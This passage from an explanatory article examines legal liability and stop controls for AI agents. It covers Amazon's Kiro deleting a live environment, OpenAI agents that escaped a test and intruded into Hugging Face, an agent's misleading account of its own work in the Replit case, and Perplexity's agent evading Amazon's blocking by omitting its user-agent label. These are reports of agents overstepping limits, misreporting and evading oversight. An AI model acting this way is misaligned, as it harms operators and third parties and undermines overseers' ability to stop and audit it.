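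A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said engineers had let the AI resolve a problem without intervening. In TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at another company, said engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands on live systems, with or without AI. TechTarget noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement that Kiro had deleted the environment. Amazon also disputed the report of a second outage, calling it entirely false, but later clarified to GeekWire that the event had happened in a part of Amazon outside its cloud business.

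Amazon is right that the permissions made the deletion possible, and any program with that role could have done the same damage. But according to the employees, Kiro chose to make the deletion. The term "user error" also doesn't distinguish the engineer who started Kiro from whoever configured the role. If the permissions were broader than expected, the engineer may not have known about them. Amazon's remedy included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, a missing control that the company was in a better position to require than one engineer was.

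The argument over what happened continued even though Amazon was the employer, the agent's maker and the operator of the damaged service, which should have made the facts unusually easy to establish. Fortune (2026) reported that, after later outages in Amazon's retail business, an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it.

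### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers both users' understanding of AI systems and their control over them. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

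A button that stops an agent halfway through replacing a database would fit that last requirement poorly. A list of phrases that the user has to guess, like the one in Yue's version of OpenClaw, would also be hard to justify.

However, Article 14 would probably not have applied to Yue's agent, because the article covers only high-risk systems. These include AI used for certain listed purposes, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control, and AI that is a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, but one that books holidays or sorts a private inbox would not.

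The application dates have also moved. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Under that timetable, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. Companies can check the Act's consolidated text to confirm which dates apply.

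An organisation that uses a high-risk system has duties of its own under Article 26. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and it must suspend the system if it has reason to think its use presents a serious risk. An employer that tells an untrained clerk to supervise an agent, without giving the clerk authority to stop it, would break this rule even if the agent has a stop button.

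Neither article determines who compensates a victim. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If several companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. The directive covers destroyed data only if the owner did not use it for professional purposes. A family might therefore have a claim if an agent deleted its photographs, but a business that lost its customer database would have to rely on other law.

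### Mistakes made with someone else's agent

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, a contract can be binding even if no person reviewed what the electronic agents did. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start or respond to transactions without a person reviewing them, which includes an ordinary online checkout.

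Section 10 of the Act lets individuals undo some mistakes. Suppose someone types 12 tickets instead of 2 into an airline's website, and the site sells them immediately without giving the buyer a chance to check. The buyer can undo the purchase if they promptly tell the airline, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the tickets, and haven't benefited from them. The airline can't remove this right in its terms and conditions.

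The rule protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent, so it fits badly when the buyer's own agent makes the mistake. When OpenAI's Operator bought eggs for Fowler, he made no error on the shop's website, because he wasn't using it. If the shop displayed a page for checking the order, it also gave a chance to correct a mistake, and Operator clicked past it. A customer in that position may have a better argument against the agent's maker than against the shop, or may have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

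Under the Act's official comments, an electronic agent is a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. The comments also leave courts room to adjust this rule if programs one day act autonomously. Until courts do so, users should assume that a purchase by their agent counts as their own. An agent should therefore show its user the final order before it pays, because the user no longer sees the shop's confirmation page.

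### Agents acting through a user's account

The leading court case on agents that use a customer's account is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon while the customer is signed in. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against breaking into computers, and a similar California law. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), Amazon alleged that the assistant's requests resembled ordinary browsing and continued after several demands to stop.

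On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems. Jones Day (2026) reported that the judge found "strong evidence" of unauthorised access after Amazon had sent its demand. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) concluded that a customer's consent might not be enough once a website has expressly refused. The order never took effect, because higher courts put it on hold during the appeal.

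The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the injunction on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the court as saying that when a customer sends the assistant to Amazon, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers". ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) reproduces the judges' explanation of how the layers fit together. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. The judges concluded that the assistant could not work wholly independently.

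Someone could reach a different conclusion about the same arrangement, since the user chooses the task but Perplexity's servers determine how the assistant carries it out. The ruling is also limited, because the court was deciding only whether Amazon was likely to win and expressly declined to extend its reasoning to other facts or laws, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, on Eric Goldman's blog.

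The decision helps people who want to choose their own software, but if the user is the one who accesses a website, the user may also be legally responsible when that access breaks the law. The case concerned an assistant that went where its users sent it. The decision leaves open who "accessed" a site if an agent goes there by mistake or because it followed instructions on a malicious web page.

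### Is stopping a legal problem?

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that lawmakers who ask for a "kill switch" misunderstand what stopping involves. Besides a technical means, a stop needs someone with the authority to use it, agreement on what evidence justifies using it, and a decision about whose knowledge counts. Perez finds that the law rarely settles these matters. Of 40 AI laws, policies and other governance instruments, only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none gave a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when a system may restart. The EU's duty to suspend a risky system, for example, does not specify who may order the suspension or when the system can resume.

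Perez's simplest example is an escalator accident that involved no AI. A man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, on 27 February 2026. People passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The button worked and anyone was allowed to press it, but someone still had to decide to do so.

Perez had two language models independently classify about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases left after screening, nobody stopped the system. This figure probably overstates how often oversight fails. Many of the cases involve things like deepfakes, where the harm may continue after the program has finished running. Incidents that somebody stopped early are also less likely to make the news, and reports often omit how a system was set up, as Wang and colleagues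 found with their own incidents.

Perez also examined what was missing when a stop had been possible. For false information and for economic and social harms, it was mostly legal authority, while for physical harms and for agents, it was mostly the technical ability to stop. The latter finding is hard to reconcile with Perez's conclusion that stopping is not fundamentally an engineering problem. Summer Yue had the authority to stop her own agent and good evidence that she should, but she lacked a control that worked from her phone, which clearer authority would not have given her.

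Perez is more convincing about people who are harmed by somebody else's agent. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face blocked the intrusion, but it could not shut down the agents and did not know whom to ask, because it did not know where they came from. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later. The users of AWS Cost Explorer could not stop Kiro either, since they had never dealt with it.

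Legal duties could help in such cases by making specific parties responsible for building the missing controls. Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where someone could halt it, emergency powers over the infrastructure agents run on, and access to the evidence for supervisors and independent evaluators. In the PocketOS case, a duty of this kind might have required the hosting company to delay a database deletion so that the customer could cancel it. The customer couldn't have built that control, and the hosting company might not have built it voluntarily. Every added stopping point can also be misused, as Perez accepts, so lawmakers would have to specify who is responsible for a mistaken stop.

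### Records for assigning responsibility

None of these rules can be applied fairly without knowing what happened. An investigator needs to be able to establish:

- who gave the agent each permission, when, under which account, and whether a narrower permission was available
- what the user saw, including the exact wording of each approval prompt, how long it was on the screen and how the user answered
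- which control the user tried, when each part of the system received the order, and what kept running afterwards

Take the travel-booking agent again, and suppose that it has bought a ticket for the wrong month. The times here are invented:

| Time | Event | Who recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:10 | The user asks for a flight to Lisbon on 12 June | The agent maker's server |
| 10:03:40 | The agent selects 12 July, and the date appears on the screen | The remote browser |
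| 10:04:05 | The user presses stop | The user's web page |
| 10:04:06 | The order to stop arrives and joins a queue | The agent maker's server |
| 10:04:20 | The airline receives payment | The airline |

The full record shows that the user caught the mistake in 25 seconds and pressed the right button 15 seconds before the payment, so the agent's maker should answer for the loss. From the first and last entries alone, it would look as if the user had failed to supervise the agent. If the order to stop had arrived after the payment, the investigator would need to ask whether anyone could reasonably be expected to notice the mistake within 40 seconds.

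Software outside the model should write these records, somewhere the agent can't edit them. An agent's own explanation is no substitute, as Lemkin's experience with Replit's agent showed. Companies should also keep earlier versions of their incident reports, so that outsiders can see if someone has removed a cause. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act will require organisations to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Access to detailed records should be limited, because screenshots of a person's browser can include their messages and bank balance.

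The records must also separate the agent's actions from the user's. On the user's computer, a separate account or a tag on the agent's processes can do this. A website needs a signal from the agent itself, which was one of the issues in the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. According to SCC Online (2026), Perplexity chose not to send a label, called a user-agent string, that would have shown Amazon that an agent was at work. Amazon had said the label would let it block the agent. Agent makers therefore have a reason to omit the label that would show, after something went wrong, whether a person or an agent had placed the order.
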